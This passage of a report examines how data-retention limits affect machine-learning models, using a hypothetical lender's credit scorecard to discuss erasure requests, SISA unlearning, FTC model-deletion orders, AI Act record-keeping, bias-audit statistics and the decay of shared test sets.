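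If the model is anonymous, the lender can keep it indefinitely and use it to preserve what it learned from deleted files. For logistic regression, the lender can do this approximately by storing the old weights, w₀, and a table H, which has the same shape as A but weights each borrower by p(1 − p), where p is the old model's prediction. At the next refit, it adds a penalty of ½(w − w₀)·H(w − w₀) to the error on the new loans. H measures how firmly the old loans determined each weight, so the new weights can change easily only where the old evidence was weak. This works well as long as the weights do not change much. The lender can shrink H if it thinks the old loans are out of date.

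The limited-retention theorem shows that the lender could also preserve old averages by choosing which recent files to keep, but a company that is allowed to keep its model does not need to. The lender still cannot use the model to answer new questions, such as how a new input would have performed in the old recession.

### Requests to remove someone from a model

If a model is not anonymous, people can exercise their rights against it as well as against the training data. Under CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), a company that receives an erasure request and still holds the training data should by default delete the person's records and retrain the model. It can handle several requests in one retraining, and the GDPR's two-month extension gives it up to three months to do so. The company must then give its users the new version and, if necessary,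 require them by contract to stop using the old one.

This default does not apply if retraining would be disproportionate. A regulator would weigh the sensitivity of the data, and the harm their disclosure could do, against the cost and difficulty of retraining. In one example from CNIL, a public figure asks a developer to remove their data from a large language model that gives correct information about their public role. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer can in principle refuse. In the other, an insurance model reveals how the insurer settled one person's claim. The developer could not anonymise the model without making it perform worse, and the person had not objected to the training, but the developer must still in principle offer a solution.

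The solution may be a filter that checks the system's answers before users see them. The company has to show that the filter works and that users cannot bypass it. CNIL prefers filters that use general rules to detect personal data and replace them with codes, rather than a list of people who have complained. Such a list is sensitive, and gaps in the system's answers might reveal who is on it. CNIL also expects companies to keep up with research, because a request they can refuse today may become feasible later.

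### What deletion does to exact retraining

Retraining a model without one person's data requires everyone else's records, and a deletion rule removes those too. Suppose the lender fits its model on 120,000 labelled loans under 24-month retention. The oldest 10,000 files reach their deadline a month later, 60,000 are gone after six months, and none are left after a year. If a borrower asked the lender after six months to remove their influence from the model, the lender could fit a new model on the loans it has now, but it could no longer reproduce the old model without that borrower's data.

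CNIL does not require a company to keep training data just to be able to retrain if it can no longer identify the people in that data. This is sensible, since otherwise one person's right to removal would force the company to store everyone else's records. But it also means that a company that obeys the storage limit can lose the ability to retrain, which is the best remedy. Someone who finds their details in a chat model's answers after the developer has deleted the training set may get only a filter.

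The problem is less serious for a company that often retrains from scratch. The lender will train its next annual model on newer loans, so the borrower's influence will end when that model replaces the old one, unless the lender continues training from the old weights or uses the penalty described above.

### Unlearning by retraining one part

Retraining a scorecard takes seconds, but retraining a large neural network can take weeks, which is why researchers developed machine unlearning. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, set a strict standard: after unlearning, the model must be one that training without the deleted record could equally well have produced. Their method is called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. With the lender's 120,000 loans, it would work as follows:

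1. The lender splits the loans at random into 20 shards of 6,000.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard and passes no information between them.
3. It divides each shard into 50 slices of 120 loans and adds the slices to the training one at a time, saving a copy of the model's weights before each new slice.
4. To score an applicant, it asks all 20 models and combines their answers by a vote or an average.
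5. To remove a borrower, it finds the shard and slice that contain the file, deletes the file, loads the copy saved before that slice, and trains that one model again from there.

For a single request, the method can be up to 510 times as fast as retraining on everything, with a factor of 20 from the shards and up to 25.5 from the slices. In tests with 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues measured much smaller speedups because they processed several requests together.

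| Dataset | Requests | Speed-up | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| SVHN (photos of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| ImageNet (photos in 1,000 categories) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

The ImageNet models did badly because each one was trained on too few examples of each category. Starting from a network already trained on other pictures cut the loss to about 2 points. The lender could have similar trouble, since each shard would contain only 180 defaults.

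The method saves much less retraining as requests accumulate. Eight random requests affect about seven of the 20 shards, and 60 affect about 19. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops helping once there are about three requests per shard. If 1% of the lender's borrowers asked each year, a three-month batch would contain 300 requests, and the lender would have to retrain every shard from near the beginning. The method also requires storing 1,000 copies of the weights. Slicing does not help with decision trees, which must be rebuilt from scratch when new data arrive.

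SISA also does not resolve the conflict with storage limits, because the lender needs the other 5,999 files in a shard to retrain it. This kind of unlearning saves computing time, but a company can use it only while it still has the data.

### What unlearning cannot do for generative models

Chat and image models raise a further difficulty, because people care about what the models produce as well as what went into them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal, which eliminates the effect of chosen training data, from suppression, which makes chosen outputs less likely. Research on generative models often calls both "unlearning", but neither can replace the other.

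A filter that blocks someone's phone number leaves the number in the model, where a different prompt might bring it out. If a law requires the company to remove the data, a filter probably does not comply. Even if a developer retrains the model without one person's records, a user could type in that person's address and age, and the model might correctly predict their health from what it learned about similar people. Retraining without the records may be enough for someone who objects that the company used their data without consent, but not for someone who fears exposure.

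Removal is also hard to carry out. Deletion laws are usually written for companies that can look up records by account, but a generative model's training data is rarely organised by person. If someone asks an image company to delete pictures of them, the company has to decide whether to include family photos and pictures where they appear in the background. Methods like SISA have to be part of the training from the start, so a developer cannot apply them to a finished model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. A filter that suppresses a particular secret may need to store that secret in order to recognise it.

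Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full compliance, and they advise lawmakers to judge companies by reasonable best efforts. Several of them work for Google or Microsoft, which would benefit from that standard. But their main points follow from how the models work, so readers need not take them on trust. CNIL's guidance of January 2026 also treats retraining as the most effective remedy and filters as an imperfect alternative.

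### When removal exposes the people who stayed

Even exact retraining can harm privacy. Cohen and colleagues show this with a median, the middle value in a sorted list. Suppose a company publishes the median income of five borrowers who earn 20,000, 25,000, 30,000, 41,000 and 60,000 euros. The median is 30,000. The borrower earning 60,000 then asks for deletion, and the company publishes the median of the remaining four. If it uses the lower of the two middle values, the new figure is 25,000, so the deletion has revealed another borrower's income.

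An exact median arguably exposes someone's income from the start, so Cohen and colleagues construct a task that a company can perform once under differential privacy, a method that adds enough random noise to hide any one person's contribution. If the company retrains perfectly after each deletion and publishes the result, an attacker who controls a few of the records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset. The attacker needs more records as the dataset grows, but that number can grow as slowly as one likes.

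A simpler version of the attack shows how it works, though it needs many more records. The company counts the copies of each item in its data and publishes how many of those counts leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The attacker has put in many copies of every item, always a multiple of 3, and wants to know which items other people hold. To ask about a group of items, the attacker deletes two copies of each. The count for each item in the group now leaves a remainder of 2 if someone else also holds the item and 1 if nobody does, so the published number shows how many items in the group other people hold. The attacker then deletes one more copy of each to restore the multiple of 3, and asks about another group. With enough answers, even slightly noisy ones, the attacker can work out every item that other people hold.

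The task is artificial, and nobody has shown such an attack on a credit model. But the result shows that imitating perfect retraining, the aim of most definitions of unlearning, does not guarantee privacy for the people whose data remain. Cohen and colleagues propose a different standard, under which someone who sees the original model and the deletions should learn nothing more about those people than the original model and the deleted records already reveal. Exact sums meet this standard, which supports keeping the lender's monthly totals. For other models, a company can reduce the risk by handling deletions in batches, as CNIL allows, which leaves an attacker fewer versions to compare.

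### Orders to destroy models

A company that collected or kept data unlawfully may also have to delete the model trained on it. Everalbum is the best-known US example. Its photo-storage app, Ever, launched in 2015 and added face recognition, on by default, in February 2017. According to the FTC, only users in three US states and the European Union could turn it off. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept the photos indefinitely.

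The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to destroy:

- the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts
- the face embeddings it had computed from users' photos, as the World Privacy Forum reported
- the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos

The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) quotes the order as covering any model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users, so even a model trained mostly on lawful photos would have to be deleted. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a model is a product of its data, so deleting only the data would leave the company with part of what it gained. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

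The 2022 Weight Watchers order applied the same principle to models built on children's data. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete the images from its facial-recognition system and any algorithms developed with them. The Alexa settlement did not require Amazon to delete algorithms.

The FTC appears to have used the remedy less since its leadership changed in early 2025. In January, days before the change, it finalised an order requiring the location-data broker Gravy Analytics to delete its historical data and the products it had developed from them. In December it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, on the grounds that the order burdened innovation, according to Alston & Bird's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*. The Rytr order did not concern model deletion, but setting it aside suggests that the agency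 has become more reluctant to restrict AI companies.

The dating site OkCupid settled with the FTC on 30 March 2026 over sharing users' data with another company in violation of its own privacy promises. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) reports that the order prohibits the site and its affiliate from misrepresenting how they collect and disclose data. Hughes and Whitford reported that, on the same day, Commissioner Mark Meador said deletion remained possible but a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem".

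OkCupid gave about three million user photos to the facial-recognition company Clarifai in 2014. As a result of the OkCupid case, Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The FTC also still orders companies to delete data. Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026) describes a June order that required a company to delete unnecessary data and limit future storage after a breach exposed the data of more than 10.1 million students.

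European regulators have similar powers under the GDPR. According to the EDPB, they can order a company to erase the unlawfully used part of a dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model. They must keep the order proportionate and can consider whether retraining would solve the problem. European law treats an anonymous model more leniently than the Everalbum order did. If the company can show that running the model involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the company trained the model unlawfully. The regulator can still penalise the company for the training.

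Suppose the hypothetical lender forgot to delete its oldest files and trained on all 480,000 labelled loans instead of the 120,000 it was allowed to use. If it had recorded which files it used to train each model, it could show the regulator which models were affected and retrain them on the 120,000 permitted loans. Without such a record, it might have to discard every model from the period.

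## How can a model be evaluated once its old data are deleted?

A company that deletes its training records but keeps the trained model still has to check whether the model works. To do that, it needs records with known outcomes that it did not use for training. Deletion rules remove these test records too. The records are hard to replace because the company cannot run a new model on monthly totals or an old model's weights.

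### Tests that need old records

Suppose the invented lender wants to replace its scorecard with a more flexible model and to know how that model would have performed in earlier years. A realistic backtest has to reproduce the label delay, so the lender fits the model on loans from months 1 to 12, whose last outcomes arrive at the end of month 24, and tests it on loans from months 25 to 36. With 48 labelled months, it can repeat the test with both periods moved a year later. With the 12 labelled months that a 24-month limit leaves, it can't run the test at all. It could fit the model on nine months and test it on the next three, but the model would learn from outcomes that the lender did not yet know when it made the test loans.

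The lender also needs to know whether this year's model is better than last year's. Suppose the lender's notes show that the old model's miss rate, the share of defaults it rated as safe, was 30% on loans from two years ago, and the new model's is 28.3% on last year's loans. The new model may be better, or the year may have been easier. The difference could also be due to chance, because with 3,600 defaults in each year, the 95% interval around the 1.7-point difference is about plus or minus 2.1 points.

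Running both models on the same loans removes the difference between years and much of the chance error. Suppose both models miss 900 of last year's 3,600 defaults, only the old one misses another 180, and only the new one misses another 120. The difference is still 1.7 points, but the interval shrinks to about 0.9 points either way because it now depends almost entirely on the 300 defaults where the models disagree. The lender can make this comparison under a 24-month limit if it has kept the old model and still collects every input that model uses. It may not be able to if an input is lost, as happened to German lenders when discharges older than six months were removed from credit reports.

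To investigate a past decision, a lender needs the applicant's file. Suppose the lender refuses someone in March 2026, deletes the application in March 2028, and receives a complaint in May 2028. It may still have the model and the cut-off it used, but it can't recalculate the score without the application. The GDPR's exception for legal claims doesn't help, because the lender has already deleted the file. Neither side can then show whether the lender treated the applicant correctly.

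A bias audit, which compares a model's errors across groups of people, needs many old records because small groups produce few defaults. Reproducing a published result requires the records the original researchers used. The political-science site Good Authority published the objection that rules forcing researchers to destroy their data after a study make replication impossible, and that some people expect more fraud as a result.

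### How much unfairness one year of loans can reveal

Of the lender's 10,000 monthly loans, 500 go to self-employed borrowers. If they default at 3%, 12 labelled months contain 6,000 of their loans and 180 defaults. Suppose the model marks some loans as risky, and the lender charges those borrowers more. If 54 of the 180 defaults were on loans that the model did not mark, the measured miss rate for this group is 30%. The 95% interval around a measured rate p, based on n defaults, is approximately:

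p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model misses 30% of 180 defaults, the margin of error is plus or minus 6.7 percentage points, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 37%. With 48 labelled months there are 720 defaults, which reduces the margin to plus or minus 3.3 points and narrows the range to between 27% and 33%.

To show unfairness, an auditor must also compare the group with the other borrowers. The last column of the table gives the gap in miss rates that a standard test would detect four times out of five. This gap is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between the two groups.

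| Loans used for the test | Defaults in the group | 95% interval around 30% | Gap the test would usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 labelled months | 180 | ±6.7 points | 10 points |
| All 48 labelled months | 720 | ±3.3 points | 5 points |
| One fifth of 12 months | 36 | ±15 points | 22 points |
| One fifth of 48 months | 144 | ±7.5 points | 11 points |

With one year of loans, an auditor would usually notice if the model missed 40% of defaults among the self-employed and 30% among everyone else. If the model missed 35% among the self-employed, the auditor would probably need four years of loans to notice. The last two rows are more realistic for a lender that must also fit its model on the same records. A lender that sets aside a fifth of a single year's loans for testing could overlook very large gaps between the two groups.

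Repaid loans that the model wrongly marked as risky are easier to study, because most people repay. One year of data contains 5,820 repaid loans to the self-employed. If the model wrongly marked 20% of them as risky, the margin of error would be about one percentage point either way, so a year of data is enough to find fairly small gaps in how often good borrowers pay too much. Neither calculation covers the people the lender refused, because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid, however long it keeps their applications.

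A longer history has a drawback here too, because pooling four years of data gives only the average gap over that time. Acceptable results for older applicants could hide a model's poor treatment of recent ones.

### What the AI Act requires companies to keep

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for "high-risk" systems, which include systems for judging people's creditworthiness. If the lender's scorecard falls within the Act, the lender must keep the system's paperwork for ten years after putting it into service, according to *Article 18* in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act. The full list in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* includes the technical documentation, the quality management papers, the declaration that the system conforms to the Act, and any approvals and decisions by outside assessors, but no datasets.

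The Act also covers logs, which a system generates automatically as it runs. Article 19, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires them to be kept for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU internal governance rules keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

These duties have not begun, because the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law. A private company's system already in service on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Refitting the same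 scorecard on newer loans may not count as such a change, but replacing it with a different type of model probably would.

Documentation can't replace a test set. Suppose the lender puts a model into service in January 2028 and keeps the documentation until January 2038. The newest labelled loans it could have tested the model on date from about January 2027, and under a 24-month limit it must delete them by January 2029. For the next nine years, nobody will be able to check the miss rate recorded in the documentation. If only the overall rate was recorded, nobody can work out the rate for the self-employed. If a programming error spoiled the test, the wrong figure will stay in the file. The documentation can still show what the lender tested and what it knew at the time, which may matter in a dispute.

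The AI Act defines testing data as data used for an independent evaluation of a system before it goes on the market or into service, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act. The Act sets quality standards for such data but does not override the GDPR, so a company can't treat it as a general permission to store test records.

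The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems directly, can order a company under its supervision to keep all data and documents needed to judge whether it complies. Like the order to preserve ChatGPT logs, such an order would protect only what the company still had when it was issued.

### Sensitive data for bias checks

Some audits need data that the GDPR specially protects, such as ethnic origin, health or religion. Until July 2026, Article 10(5) of the AI Act set out when developers of high-risk systems could use such data to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved those conditions to a new Article 4a, which already applies. It also extended the permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to those that develop or use other AI systems. Its preamble explains that bias can arise in those cases as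 well, for example in tools that score applications for public permits.

The company may use these data only if it cannot correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must pseudonymise the records, control and document access to them, and write down why it needed them. No other party may receive or access the data. The company must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for such processing to remain limited to what is strictly necessary, and the final text includes that limit.

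Suppose the lender learns the ethnic origin of some of its borrowers, finds that the model misses more defaults in one group, and refits the model until the gap closes. It must then delete the ethnic data. When it refits the model a year later, the gap may return, and the lender would have to collect the data again to detect it. It could keep each group's miss rate if the groups were large enough for the figures to be anonymous. Article 4a does not define when a company has corrected a bias, so a careful lender would set an end date for the correction in advance and allow time for a final test.

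Self-employment, age and sex are not specially protected categories, so the ordinary GDPR rules apply to audits by those characteristics. CNIL's allowance for keeping training data to measure bias also applies, but only where summary statistics would not be enough. For a model the lender has already tested, stored error counts for each group might be enough, but they could not show how a future model would treat the same people.

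CNIL counts tests of a finished product as part of development, which can last from a few weeks to several months. It counts later performance checks as maintenance, so a company needs a separate justification for keeping a test set after launch. CNIL also expects companies that use open data to take the source's retention period into account. This expectation affects many of the test sets researchers share.

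### Shared test sets that lose records

A rule at Twitter, now X, led researchers to measure how deletion affects test sets. The platform generally let them publish only the ID numbers of the posts in a large dataset, not the text. Anyone reusing the dataset had to download the posts again and could not get those that had since disappeared.

Zubiaga (2017), in *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, collected 30 datasets about news events as they happened between 2012 and 2016, then tried to download them all again in May 2016. Of 147 million posts, 81.4% were still available, but some of the older datasets had lost more than 30%. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* found in 2022 that 10.8% of posts were gone within ten days and about half after ten years.

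The words in the posts that survived in Zubiaga's datasets still resembled the originals, but details such as authors and retweet counts did not. The finding about words is only moderately reassuring, because a statistical test can miss a real difference. The datasets also covered elections, sports and disasters, which give users and moderators fewer reasons to remove posts than hate speech does.

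*Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions* (Küpfer, 2024) measured how many posts in 16 datasets from political science papers were still available in May 2023. On average, 36% of posts survived in the six datasets on subjects such as violence, hate speech or disinformation, compared with 78% in the other ten. In a dataset of violent posts around the 2020 US election, 35,552 of 215,923 posts (16.5%) remained. The original study had found that such posts targeted women in politics more often than men, but that effect was close to zero in the surviving posts.

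Küpfer then resampled the surviving posts so that the politicians they mentioned had the same mix of party and gender as in the original data. The estimate for women no longer differed significantly from the published one, although its margin of error was much wider. Küpfer could do this only because the original study had published the mix. Before deleting its files, the lender could prepare for the same problem by recording how many loans and defaults it had in each group.

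Deletion can also remove almost all of a category. Evans, Moniz and Coheur (2024), in *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing*, tried to download 127,491 posts from earlier datasets on hate speech and sexism, and 45.6% were gone. One widely used dataset had contained 1,970 posts that its creators labelled racist, and only 12 remained. Of the missing posts, 1,920 came from accounts that Twitter had suspended. Evans and colleagues concluded that comparing their results with the published ones on that dataset would be invalid. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) describes an earlier attempt to replicate results on the same dataset after some of the posts had gone, and warns that such attempts become more prone to error as a dataset shrinks.

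These extreme losses come largely from moderators removing the material the researchers wanted to study. A lender that deletes every file at the same age would not lose its records of defaults in this way, but one that erased defaults more often than repaid loans could have a milder version of the problem.

### What the losses do to scores

A model's test score can rise just because difficult records are deleted. Suppose a benchmark contains 800 easy posts, of which a model classifies 90% correctly, and 200 hard ones, of which it gets half right, for an overall accuracy of 82%. If a tenth of the easy posts and half of the hard ones are deleted, 720 easy and 100 hard posts remain, and the same model scores about 85%. Someone who compared this score with a rival's published 82% on the full benchmark could wrongly conclude that the model was better.

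For *Vax-Culture*, Zarei, Christensen and colleagues (2023) labelled 6,373 real posts about vaccines. About nine months after they finished collecting, 73% of the posts were still available. They trained and tested the same type of language model on the full dataset and again on the surviving posts. The table gives the F1 scores, out of 100, which combine the share of the model's positive labels that were right with the share of true cases it found.

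| Task | All posts | Surviving posts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the post for, against or unsure about vaccines? | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| Does it contain misleading information? | 70.7 | 71.9 |
| Whom or what does it criticise? | 44.7 | 42.0 |
| Whom or what does it support? | 32.8 | 29.4 |

Anti-vaccine posts fell from 43.8% of the dataset to 38.6%, and posts with misleading information fell from 38.9% to 34.2%. Zarei and colleagues suggest that people may have changed their minds, but account suspensions could also explain the drop.

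The experiment does not isolate the effect of a shrinking test set, because the training posts changed too. The differences are also small. With test sets of roughly 1,275 and 930 posts, chance alone could change accuracy on the first task by more than the 2.1 points that Zarei and colleagues measured. The results still show that losing a quarter of a dataset can raise or lower scores by about as much as the improvements researchers often report.

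Organisers of research competitions usually score all entrants on the posts that are still available when the contest ends. This is fair to the entrants, but a team that tries the same task two years later is tested on a different set of posts. Zubiaga cites competitions in which participants could not retrieve about 9% to 15% of the posts. *EveTAR* (2017), which describes a collection for testing searches of Arabic posts, reports that around 40% of the posts people had judged for relevance were inaccessible. Removing accounts that no longer worked cut the whole collection from 590 million posts to 355 million.

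### Newer test sets made from videos

Video benchmarks have the same weakness, because researchers often share them as YouTube links. According to *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022), a large portion of Kinetics, a standard benchmark for recognising human actions, was no longer available through its official links. The researchers used a copy that another organisation hosted. Such copies keep the benchmark stable by restoring deleted videos, including those that people removed themselves.

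The losses can also be small. *MR. Video* (2025) tested its system on a benchmark of long videos and left out four that had disappeared by 1 March 2025. *HAPACT* (2026), another benchmark, uses clips from a film channel instead of videos from individual users. An earlier study found that only 0.3% of that channel's videos disappeared in eight months of 2020. Film companies delete videos less often than private people do, but their clips look less like what private people record.

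Some dataset makers deliberately accept losing data. *VidChapters-7M* (2023) distributes links so that when an owner deletes a video, it also drops out of the dataset, and its makers planned to withdraw each old version a few weeks after replacing it. Küpfer reports that TikTok goes further and tries to make researchers refresh their data at least every 15 days to remove anything no longer available. Both rules protect the people in the data, but they also prevent anyone from repeating an old test exactly.

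Dataset makers could at least record which version a score refers to. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) found that there was no standard process for withdrawing a dataset and that creators often withdrew them without explaining why. It recommends that repositories publish a report on each withdrawal and keep the dataset's description online. The lender could similarly attach a version number, the dates of the loans and the number of deletions to every test result.

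### What the lender could do

The lender has several ways to keep testing its models after it deletes most of its files. None of them supports every test.

| Option | Test a future model on old loans | Compare old and new models | Check a past decision | Audit for bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted holdout set | Yes, until the end date | Yes, if neither model trained on the loans | Only for people in the set | Yes |
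| Stored predictions and error counts | No | Only for models already scored | Partly, if it keeps individual scores | Only for groups chosen in advance |
| Scoring all candidates before deletion | No | Yes, for models that exist by then | No | Only for groups chosen in advance |
| Consented panel | Yes, but on few people | Yes, but imprecisely | Only for members | Weakly |
| Outside tester | While the tester holds the data | While the tester holds the data | Only if it holds the file | Not with specially protected data |

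A restricted holdout set is the most useful of these. Suppose that when a month's loans reach 24 months, the lender deletes 9,000 of the 10,000 files, moves the other 1,000 to a locked store, and deletes those at 60 months. The store would hold 36,000 files, instead of the 360,000 that keeping every file for 60 months would add. If the lender chose the files at random, the store would include only 54 defaults by self-employed borrowers, and the interval around a 30% miss rate would be about 12 points either way. If the lender instead kept all 300 defaults from each month and 700 of the 9,700 repaid loans, the store would include 540 defaults by self-employed borrowers, and the interval would be 3.9 points either way. The lender would then have to count each repaid loan as 13.9 loans when calculating default rates.

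The second design works much better for the auditor, but it keeps files longest on people who defaulted, who may be harmed most by it. A regulator could reasonably object, and the lender might accept a sample with fewer defaults and a wider interval. In either design, the lender should document that the store is only for checking accuracy and bias, deny the modelling team access to it, and honour valid erasure requests.

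The lender should also limit how often it uses the store. If it tested 20 equally good models on the 10,800 stored defaults and the models' errors were independent, luck alone would make the best one look about 0.8 points better than it was. Models tested on the same loans make similar mistakes, so the actual gain from luck would be smaller, but it would grow with each new round of candidates. The lender also can't use the store for a full backtest, because it would be fitting a model on recent loans and testing it on older ones.

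Keeping predictions and error counts requires much less personal data than keeping the old records. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text on an EU website, recommends recording a system's final performance and software versions before retiring it. It also recommends checking, before deleting data, that no regulator has ordered the company to keep them. The lender could record performance for each year's loans by counting defaults and repayments for each group in ten bands of predicted risk. With 180 defaults a year among the self-employed, each band would average 18. Monthly tables would average 1.5 per band, which might expose individuals. To answer complaints, the lender would need each person's score and the inputs behind it, which are personal data and need their own retention period.

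Before each deletion, the lender can also run every model it may later want to compare on the files due to be deleted. For each pair of models, it should store how many defaults both missed and how many only one missed, since those counts give the narrower interval. It can then link comparisons across years: if model B beat model A on the 2025 loans and model C beat B on the 2026 loans, C is probably better than A. This assumes the gap between A and B would have been the same in 2026. The uncertainty also grows with each comparison. If each one has an interval of 0.9 points either way, a chain of four has an interval of about 1.8 points either way.

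A consented panel is a group of borrowers who agree to let the lender keep their files for longer. If 5% agreed, 48 labelled months would contain 36 defaults by self-employed borrowers, and the interval would be 15 points either way. People who expect to repay may be more willing to join, and members can withdraw. Data donation, in which social media users give researchers copies of their own data, has a similar limit. Küpfer points out that it reaches only people who consent, and that researchers who study violent posts often can't ask the people who wrote them.

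The lender could instead give its test files to a trusted outside body that runs the models and returns only the scores. This would stop the modelling team from tuning its models to the test. The storage limit would still apply, because the outside body would hold personal data and need a purpose and an end date for them. Article 4a's ban on access by other parties also appears to rule out this arrangement for specially protected data. Küpfer describes a comparable arrangement for social media, in which the German National Library collected German-language posts and planned to let people use them only within its own systems.

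Küpfer also suggests publishing a hashed version of the posts, with the text replaced by codes that can't be turned back into words directly. Other researchers could then rerun some analyses without reading the posts. The codes give limited protection, because anyone who knows the method can hash a list of common words and look for matches. Hashing would protect loan files even less, since a field such as the number of missed payments has only a few possible values.
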